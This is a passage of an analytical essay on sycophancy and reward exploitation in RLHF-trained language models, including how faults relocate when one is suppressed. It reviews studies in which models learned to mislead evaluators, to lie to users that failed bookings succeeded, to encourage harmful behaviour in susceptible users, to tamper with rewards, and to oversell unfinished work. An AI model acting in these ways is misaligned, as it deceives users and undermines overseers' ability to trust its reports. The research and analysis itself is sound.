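But developers can apply the penalty only where they know which users are mistaken. This limit supports the opposing view, that some sycophancy will remain wherever evaluators can't check the truth. Suppose that evaluators can check nine prompts in ten, and that on those a correction scores 2 points higher than agreement. On the tenth, they can't tell who is right, and agreement scores 0.5 points higher because it is pleasant. If the model starts out agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time and $\beta=0.25$, reward maximization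 almost eliminates this agreement on the first group and raises it to 76% on the second. The average falls to about 8%, so the training looks successful, and a benchmark of checkable questions would not reveal the increase.

A defender of the data-flaw view has two good replies. The first is that ignorance alone doesn't produce this result. If evaluators who can't check a claim were indifferent between agreement and disagreement, the reward gap on the tenth prompt would be zero and agreement would stay at 30%. Sharma and colleagues found that raters grew less reliable on harder misconceptions, but mostly because they became closer to indifferent. The damage in the example comes from ignorance combined with a preference for agreement, and developers can try to reduce that preference.

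The other reply is that candour may generalize, so a model trained to correct users about capital cities and drug dosages could also learn to be frank about business plans. The evidence for this is weak so far. Wei and colleagues' synthetic data worked better on plain falsehoods than on opinions, and in the ELEPHANT experiments preference training hardly changed how often a model accepted the user's framing.

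The data-flaw view is probably right about most of the sycophancy that benchmarks with answer keys can measure, and developers have already reduced much of it. The view is much less convincing for advice, criticism and expert work, where developers would need evaluators who can check the answer or don't care whether the model agrees with them. The users whose ratings are cheapest to collect often meet neither condition. Better tools would let raters check more of this work, but more capable models will also produce more work that raters can't check.

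## Exploiting the text's surface or the evaluator's beliefs

The main reason to doubt that sycophancy is the same kind of fault as padding or pet phrases is that its appeal depends on what the evaluator believes. A rater who likes bulleted lists will like them whatever the topic, but a reply that the capital of Australia is Sydney pleases only someone who already thinks so.

### A definition and a test

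An evaluator's score can depart from the true quality of a response in two ways:

$$u(x,y)=q(x,y)+f(y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad u(x,y,b)=q(x,y)+h(y,b)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $b$ is what this evaluator believes or can check. A surface exploit raises $f$, a bonus for something visible in the response alone, such as its length. A belief-tracking exploit raises $h$, a bonus that also depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator believes the answer is Sydney, $h$ is high when the response agrees and low when it doesn't.

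To tell the two apart, keep the question the same, change only the evaluator's belief, and see whether the response changes. For a wrong answer $a$, the size of the change is

$$T=P(\text{model gives }a\mid\text{evaluator believes }a)-P(\text{model gives }a\mid\text{evaluator doesn't})$$

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to 30% of users who believe it and to 1% of users who don't. Then $T$ is 29 percentage points. A model that tells everyone "Sydney" is badly informed rather than sycophantic, and its $T$ is zero. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only if the user's opinion changed the answer, so it pairs each question with a matched version that neutralizes the opinion.

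A positive $T$ is not always a fault, since a person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) therefore measures a model's stated beliefs in three conditions: when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party has, and when the user has. The shift between the first two shows how the model uses an opinion as information. Any further shift in the third comes from the opinion being the user's.

### Subtracting a bias that depends on the user

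Correcting a reward for length requires only a word count, but a correction based only on the response can miss a preference for agreement entirely. Suppose half of all users believe answer A, half believe answer B, and each gives one extra point for agreement. Averaged over users, A and B both earn an extra half point, so a regression that uses only the responses finds no bias. A model that can tell which answer each user believes still earns the full point every time by agreeing.

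To subtract the bonus, developers have to know or infer what each user believes. Suppose they infer it correctly with probability $d$ and deduct one point whenever the response agrees with the inferred belief. An agreeing response then keeps $1-d$ on average, and a disagreeing one loses $1-d$ through mistaken deductions. The remaining advantage of agreeing is

$$(1-d)-\big(-(1-d)\big)=2(1-d)$$

If developers are right 90% of the time, a fifth of the original incentive remains, and if they are right only half the time, all of it remains. The formula assumes that the model identifies the belief correctly and that the developers' mistakes are random.

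On a factual question, developers can reward the correct answer instead of subtracting anything, and the same answer key works for every user. This may be why models have improved most at resisting false claims on multiple-choice questions. Developers can also hide the user's opinion from the grader if they can identify it. Neither method helps much with the novelist's chapter, because there is no answer key and the grader can guess from the mention of three years' work what the writer hopes to hear.

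### Beliefs that the user doesn't state

Many chat products store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a stored belief or attribute sways an answer that should not depend on it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much a profile of the user affects sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model. Fourteen models answered the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user placed directly before them. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different person made little difference. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points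 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

This is close to the test for belief-tracking, because the message stayed the same and only the information about the user changed. But a profile changes many things at once, and part of the effect was not specific to the user. Long conversations about someone's life also raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different person. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it slightly. The profile also had less effect when other text separated it from the message. With 32,000 tokens of science and mathematics in between, the profile added 3.87 points.

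Models can also infer what a user wants to hear. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the three most likely "mental models" of the person who wrote a message. For questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. For ordinary chatbot requests, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

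The researchers also had models score users on traits such as validation-seeking, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict those scores. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions reduced social sycophancy, which suggests that the assumptions influence the response and are not just explanations produced on request. However, the direction for "objectivity-seeking" had the opposite effect from the one they expected.

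*Social Priors* (2026) found a related pattern after training a model to be antisocial. That model had the lowest sycophancy scores of any tested. In one example, it said the user was treating a task "as a tool for emotional leverage", whereas the original model described a user who wanted balance or fairness.

The assumptions are often crude. When people chose the best of three descriptions that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, they picked the first a little over 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though the test was hard because all three were plausible. Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective information from an AI than from another person asked the same question. They suggest that models trained on human conversation miss this difference and offer reassurance the user wasn't looking for.

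### How the other faults fare

The entries in this table are mostly predictions from what is known about each fault's causes, not results of running the test.

| Fault | Does the reward depend on the evaluator? | Does the response change with the evaluator's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess length | A little, since some people like detail | No |
| Stylistic tics | A little, since tastes differ | No |
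| Over-refusal | Yes, since some people want more caution | Seldom, but it changes with the user's apparent purpose |
| Hallucination | Yes, if some evaluators can check and others can't | Probably not |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Yes |

The test has to change only the user's belief, because a response can also depend on the user's settings. For example, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more often to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, but this had nothing to do with what those users thought about goblins.

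Hallucination is hard to classify as exploiting either the text's surface or the evaluator's beliefs. An invented birthday may satisfy a stranger but not the person's mother, so its reward depends on what the evaluator can check. But the model may invent the same date for both, so it doesn't necessarily tailor its answer to the evaluator's beliefs. Guessing can also raise a model's score when the grader knows every answer, because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know". A single answer key can be used to penalize hallucinations whatever users believe.

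A model could still learn to hallucinate selectively. Researchers could test for this by asking it the same obscure questions under two conditions, telling it either that the reader has a reference book or that the reader has no way to check the answers. If the model admitted ignorance more often to the reader with the book, it would be using hallucination to exploit a particular evaluator's inability to check.

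### Convincing evaluators who can't check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training makes models more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained small models with RLHF, then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge the outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the students had ten minutes for each program, and both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

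| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

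After training, people approved of the outputs more, even though they were barely more correct. The trained question-answering model gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. Faulty programs often passed all of these tests.

The question-answering result is now in serious doubt. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly from such examples. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could judge only how plausible an argument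 sounded.

The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but they supplied the full passages, used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They had the computing budget for little more, so they didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They did find that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too. The critics replied that the paper never mentions this.

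The critique leaves little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the question-answering model to mislead people. It leaves intact the narrower conclusion that training rewards whatever sounds right when neither the model nor the grader has the information needed to settle a question. Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits that conclusion, since models trained on a reward for actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

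The model didn't track anyone's beliefs in either version of the experiment. It had no information about which reader would judge its argument, and its methods worked on readers in general. By the definition above, a plausible argument is a surface exploit if it earns the same bonus from every grader who can't see the passage, even though a word count wouldn't reveal it. Whether an exploit is surface or belief-tracking therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to fix. A surface exploit can be very hard to remove when it earns its reward through general persuasiveness.

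### Targeting the users who can be swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and gave it information about those users. In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

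The most important experiment concerned users who wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. Only some of them, the susceptible users, rewarded the model for encouraging it. The prompt included background on each user, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the others appropriate advice. The result held when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

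Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that encouragement gains the model one point from a susceptible user and loses it one point from anyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per conversation on average, while one that encourages only the susceptible users gains 0.02. Encouragement can therefore raise the model's average score even when only 2% of users are susceptible, provided the model can tell who they are.

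Strictly, the model tracked users' susceptibility rather than a belief, but this makes the fault hard to repair in the same way. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

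The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The study shows that a model can learn in training to identify such users if they exist and the prompt contains signs of who they are, but it doesn't measure how many real users resemble them. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update is a partial real-world counterpart because it also used thumbs-up ratings, but the flattery that users ridiculed was widespread and obvious rather than limited to a few vulnerable people.

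Williams and colleagues also explain that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about which rater will score its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early helpfulness data, are an exception because they reveal their views as they type. This is another reason not to let people score answers to their own questions.

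### Habits and the pursuit of approval

Belief-tracking could come from many separate habits or from a deeper tendency to seek approval. Ajeya Cotra described the second possibility in a 2021 guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. The post compares people training a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates, whom Cotra calls Saints, really want to help. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Schemers have their own plans and behave well only until they are in charge. All three can pass any interview the child could devise.

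In this sense, a sycophantic model pursues human approval as a goal, and flattery is only one way to get it. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that puts clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. If people discover the deception and penalize it, the model might start doing what they really want, or it might get better at hiding what it does. Cotra says it isn't clear how anyone would tell which had happened. Ye and colleagues recount that most later research on sycophancy dropped the assumption of a motive.

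A model that pursued approval in general should use any information it had about the evaluator, so its answers should track the evaluator's beliefs in many ways. But repeating users' opinions doesn't show that a model pursues approval in general, because it can learn that habit without learning anything else about winning approval, just as it can learn to use bullet points.

Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether sycophancy can lead to more strategic ways of gaining reward. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, models trained to seek approval in simple interactions sometimes made this step, and standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent it. At worst, the models tampered with the reward itself. Williams and colleagues point out that this tampering was very rare and followed a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. The rewards were also flawed on purpose. The experiment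 is evidence that such generalization can occur, but weak evidence that ordinary sycophancy leads to it.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that found broader generalization than earlier work. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. This strengthens the case that one way of gaming a reward can lead to others, but the models started by gaming tests rather than by flattering anyone.

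Redwood Research's recent *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behavior that falls between a habit and the pursuit of a goal. Drawing mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it reports that current models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, most commonly on long tasks that were difficult to check. The models also tended to make excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out an omission, but were much more responsive when a human user merely hinted at one.

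The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking", but doubts that it reflects a single coherent goal and attributes most of it to a mixture of motivations that happened to do well in training. These are one person's impressions from unusually demanding use, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But they suggest that the pressure to look good on work nobody can easily check affects much more than whether a model agrees with users.

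### The case for a simpler explanation

In most tests of sycophancy, the prompt states the user's belief explicitly. "I believe the answer is B" contains the letter that the model then repeats, so the model doesn't need to understand the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs stated this simply 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. When the belief $b$ is written in the prompt, the bonus $h(y,b)$ is just another function of the prompt and the response, and a program could detect the match as easily as it counts bullet points.

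The source of the reward also supports this explanation. A paid rater who reads someone else's conversation may like a reply that agrees with the person in it. The model doesn't need to represent the rater's beliefs to earn that reward, because everything it is rewarded for is in the text.

Shapira and colleagues provide the best experimental support. The models they tested followed reliable sources more readily than users, even when the claims were false. A source's influence also grew when the researchers raised its stated accuracy from 20% to 50% and 90%. When the user and a professor each endorsed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers usually switched to the professor's, whereas a model trained to please the user should have switched to the user's.

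They then varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, although separate checks showed that the models understood the difference. If the models were flattering the user, the effect should have depended on whether the user would see the answer.

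*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copied late-layer activations from a prompt without an opinion into the same prompt with one, which reduced a Llama model's sycophancy by 36%. Copying in the other direction induced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues searched two open models for the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy, then searched again using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights appeared in both sets, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy search with new examples. Sycophancy and the models' response to reliable sources therefore share only part of a mechanism.

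This explanation probably accounts for much of the yielding on factual questions, but it has gaps. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another ordinary person, so the user has some added influence. In both conditions of the audience experiment, the models were told that only factual correctness would affect their score. This removed the incentive to please the user, so it is less surprising that the user's presence made no difference. The models also replied with a single letter, so the experiment could not test for praise or tactful silence. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that excessive praise or validation shares a mechanism with yielding on facts.

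The profile experiment is harder to explain by copying, since the user's message was identical each time. One could still defend the simpler explanation by arguing that the messages were written to suit each invented user, so a matching profile may contain words and details that make the claim look more credible, while a stranger's profile does not.

### Experiments that could decide

The two explanations make different predictions when what the prompt says and what the evaluator believes come apart.

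| Experiment | If the model matches text in the prompt | If the model tracks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the user's belief only through hints that share no wording with any answer | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts towards the belief |
| Have the user mention a friend's answer and hint at believing a different one | The answer shifts towards the friend's | The answer shifts towards the user's |
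| Say that someone with a different mistaken belief will score the response for how much they like it | The answer still follows the user | The answer follows the scorer |

In each case, researchers would need a control in which the same words come with no information about the evaluator. The third experiment would complete the audience test by giving the model something to gain from pleasing a particular person. It should also use open-ended tasks such as reviewing a novel, where the model can please that person by leaving something out.

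Researchers could look for the same difference inside a model. They would find activations that predict a belief the user has only hinted at, then alter them and see whether the response changes. If the same alteration also changed responses to stated beliefs and to beliefs stored in memory, the model would very likely be using a general representation of what the user thinks. Cheng and colleagues' steering experiment is a step towards this, but it altered the model's assumptions about what users want, not what they believe.

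A response that changes with the user's belief is sycophantic on either explanation, but the result would affect how developers could fix it. If models react mainly to stated opinions, developers can attach different opinions to copies of the same question and train the model to answer them all the same way, much as Wei and colleagues did with synthetic data. That training would have to cover combinations of hints that no developer could list in advance if models infer beliefs from a profile, a tone of voice or last month's conversation.

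## Whether suppressed faults move elsewhere

Relocation occurs when suppressing one fault makes a neighbouring one grow. For example, a model trained to ignore a list of cues about what users believe may begin to use cues that aren't on the list. The forecast assumes that this doesn't happen, or happens too rarely to matter.

The word "because" excludes several similar cases. People may notice an existing fault only after a more irritating one has gone. A fault may return unchanged, as the goblins did in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A new fault may also have a separate origin, such as a playful personality setting released alongside a fix for length. Overshooting is excluded too, because it reverses the direction of the same bias. For example, *One Bias After Another* reports that efforts to stop reward models favouring long answers can leave them preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones.

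### When theory predicts relocation

Suppose that quality, length and agreement vary independently across a model's responses, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward gives them weights $w_k$ of 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48. Training then shifts the average of feature $k$ by

$$\Delta_k=\frac{w_k}{\beta}\quad\text{(fixed penalty)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta_k=B\,\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}\quad\text{(fixed budget)}$$

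where $\beta$ is the penalty on drifting from the starting model, as before, and $B$ is the total drift that the developer allows. The squares of the three weights add up to 1, so with $\beta=1$ or $B=1$ the two formulas agree. Quality rises by 0.6, length by 0.64 and agreement by 0.48.

Now the developer removes the reward for length. Under a fixed budget, the drift that went into length goes into the other two features, so agreement rises by 0.62 instead of 0.48, and quality by 0.78 instead of 0.6. Under a fixed penalty, agreement and quality still rise by 0.48 and 0.6, and the model's total drift falls to 0.77.

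Both situations occur in practice. Picking the best of a fixed number of responses works like a fixed budget, because shrinking all the scores doesn't change which response wins. A developer who lowers $\beta$ because the model has drifted less than usual also gets the fixed-budget result. GRPO, described in the section on length, has a milder version of the same effect. It divides rewards by their spread, so removing one source of spread gives the remaining differences more weight.

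In this example, quality improves as the fault moves elsewhere, so a developer might reasonably accept the extra agreement, depending on how much harm it does.

Correlated features complicate this. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between features $j$ and $k$ in the starting model's responses, the shift under a fixed penalty becomes

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \rho_{jk}\,w_j$$

If response length and agreement have a correlation of 0.5 and the developer removes the reward for agreement, agreement still rises by $0.5\times0.64=0.32$, because rewarding length also increases agreement. If the correlation is −0.2 and the developer instead removes the reward for length, the shift in agreement would rise from 0.35 to 0.48, even under a fixed penalty.

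### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The best-known demonstration comes from computer vision. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained models to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A model could therefore do well by using these cues instead of the car.

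The researchers then tried to remove these shortcuts. The table shows results for standard training, a method that resamples the training pictures to balance the misleading cues, and their own method. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue points to the wrong answer.

| Training | Usual accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
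|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced for the object only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for the background only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Correcting for the object alone almost quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. Three other methods that used labels for only one cue showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

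The results also show that suppressing one shortcut does not always increase reliance on another. Balancing for both cues reduced both losses but greatly lowered ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues avoided most of that drop with Last Layer Ensemble, which trains separate final layers on pictures in which one cue has been altered, then weights the layers according to the kind of picture being classified. Two general-purpose training methods that used no information about the shortcuts also reduced both losses somewhat, but the most successful method required a list of the shortcuts in advance.

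A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which each cue has a weighted vote. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2. When only the background favours the wrong answer, the correct answer leads by $2+2-3=1$. After the model is trained to ignore the object, which happened to favour the correct answer, the correct answer trails by 1, although the background's weight is still 3.

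When both cues mislead, the same fix improves the margin from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures, though it can lower accuracy on others. The results of Li and colleagues fit this, since every method that used labels for one cue improved accuracy when both cues misled. Developers can stop looking for shortcuts once the real signal outweighs all the remaining ones combined.

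Something similar could happen in a chat model. Long answers often contain caveats, and a caveat may be the only part of a flattering answer that corrects the user. Shortening the answer could remove the caveat and leave the flattery.

### Reward models with shared mistakes

Developers can average several reward models in the hope that their mistakes cancel out, instead of correcting one feature at a time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested groups of five. Summaries chosen with five separately pretrained reward models had a 90% win rate over the starting model, compared with 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a typical single reward model.

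Some exploits remained. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the group, about half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on people's preferences between summaries.

The individual reward models produced the same habits, so averaging didn't push the language model towards them, and these failures are not evidence of relocation, though they are sometimes grouped with it. Averaging reduced the mistakes that differed between reward models and left the ones they shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that later work has concentrated on groups that need less compute, averaged weights and reward models with specialized parts. None of these helps much when every member gives higher scores to answers with lists.

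### A length penalty and what it changed

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran the most direct test in a language model. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a public reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. They ran this four times at each of three penalty levels, then measured several behaviours the penalty didn't target.

| Measure | No penalty | Moderate | Strong |
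|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Under the strong penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. It also got worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The same training without a penalty barely changed any of these measures, so the penalty caused the changes.

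This counts as relocation by the definition above, because suppressing length increased overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues think this happened because shorter answers leave out hedges and the reward model scores confidence as if it were quality, but they didn't check whether that scoring drove the change. Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy, which could partly be general damage from a harsh penalty. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

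Sycophancy did not change significantly. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers rose and then fell, with no trend. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model's rate, 65%, left little room for an increase. This explanation isn't very convincing, since the rate could still have risen by 35 points. A better reason for caution is that the test could have missed a modest rise, because the uncertainty at each penalty level was about six points either way.

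It also tested only one form of sycophancy. A separate analysis covered 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. This resembles the negative correlation in the worked example, so a length penalty could make a model endorse users more often. But when the models gave a bare verdict separately, the verdict had no reliable link with length.

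Other corrections to reward models have caused little visible harm. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average rate at which reward models disagreed with people across five biases from 39.4% to 32.5%, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Lamparth and colleagues tested the length correction from *One Bias After Another* on five reward models. It led to better choices among 64 responses for four of them and worse choices for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein helped develop that correction, so an independent test would be useful.

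Neither result rules out relocation, because one fault can grow while the overall score holds steady or improves. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies for biased rewards and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without enlarging another. For twelve of the remedies, researchers reported that outputs had improved but did not report what had happened to a specified set of other faults. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that relocation is rare.

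A suppressed fault could reappear in many other forms. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model they used for training. The audit tested 17 features and found that the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger judge model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### Candidate cases

**Length to formatting.** The evidence that correcting for length shifts bias to formatting is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, retrained against several other biases, favored bold text less and lists more, but nobody has tied that change to a correction for length. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure formatting, but they describe another possible shift, toward overcaution. In work by Miao and colleagues (2025), models trained with a length penalty later became overcautious and refused too much, but the researchers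 didn't compare them with models trained without the penalty.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately put much of the refusing in a separate classifier. A blocked user may not care which component is responsible, but because this was a design decision, it doesn't show that making a model refuse less causes a classifier to block more.

Training a model to avoid false answers may make it vaguer or more likely to abstain. Eisenstein and colleagues found that rewarding a small summarization model only for factual consistency made its summaries shorter and quickly reduced the share that contained numbers, since a summary without figures has fewer ways to be wrong. The evidence for a similar shift to vagueness in chat models is only suggestive. Developers want a model to abstain when it would otherwise guess, so more abstention is a fault only when the model declines questions it could have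 answered correctly.

**From open praise to flattering framing.** One comparison suggests that a model that validates users less may accept their framing more, but another contradicts this. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o but accepted their framing more often on two of three sets of prompts, though the models differ in many other ways. The Llama model adjusted to be more truthful validated users much less and didn't accept their framing more often.

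### A before-and-after panel for sycophancy

A convincing test would train two copies of one model identically, except that one would also get a remedy for open praise. Researchers would measure several other faults in both copies before and after training. If these faults increased in both copies, that would point to the ordinary training, and any further increase in the treated copy would point to the remedy.

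| Fault | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Open praise (the target) | How much more the model praises weak work when the user wrote it |
| Withheld criticism | How much less often it mentions a planted mistake when the user wrote the work |
| Flattering framing | How often it goes along with an unsupported assumption |
| Yielding | Correct answers it abandons without evidence |
| Stubbornness | Wrong answers it keeps despite good evidence |
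| Overconfidence | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
| Vagueness and abstention | Specific claims per answer, and known answers it withholds |
| Length and layout | Words, paragraph breaks, lists, bold text and exclamation marks |

A simple program can check for most of the last row. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text. Checking for withheld criticism takes more work, such as submitting the novelist's chapter once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then comparing the reviews.

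The measurements have to come from what the trained models write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from relocation, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response. The correlation formula shows that the effect of removing a reward depends on which features are correlated in the model being trained, so the same corrected reward can reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models.

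Researchers should also run the comparison twice, once with the same drift penalty for both copies and once with the penalty adjusted so that both drift equally far. If flattering framing grew only in the second run, the fixed budget would be the likely explanation, and the developer could avoid the problem by letting the model drift less. Growth in the first run would point to correlated features, which are harder to fix because the developer has to separate them in the reward.

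For the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in withheld criticism from 30% to 35%, researchers would need about 1,400 reviews from each copy. They would also need several training runs to be sure that the difference wasn't an accident of one run. With ten independent measurements and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so researchers should accept a surprising rise only if it appears again in a new experiment.

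Even if the test showed that no other fault got worse, the result would cover only the faults on the panel. If the judge shares the reward model's blind spots, it will also miss flattery subtle enough to survive the remedy, so people who know about the planted mistakes should check a sample of the reviews themselves.
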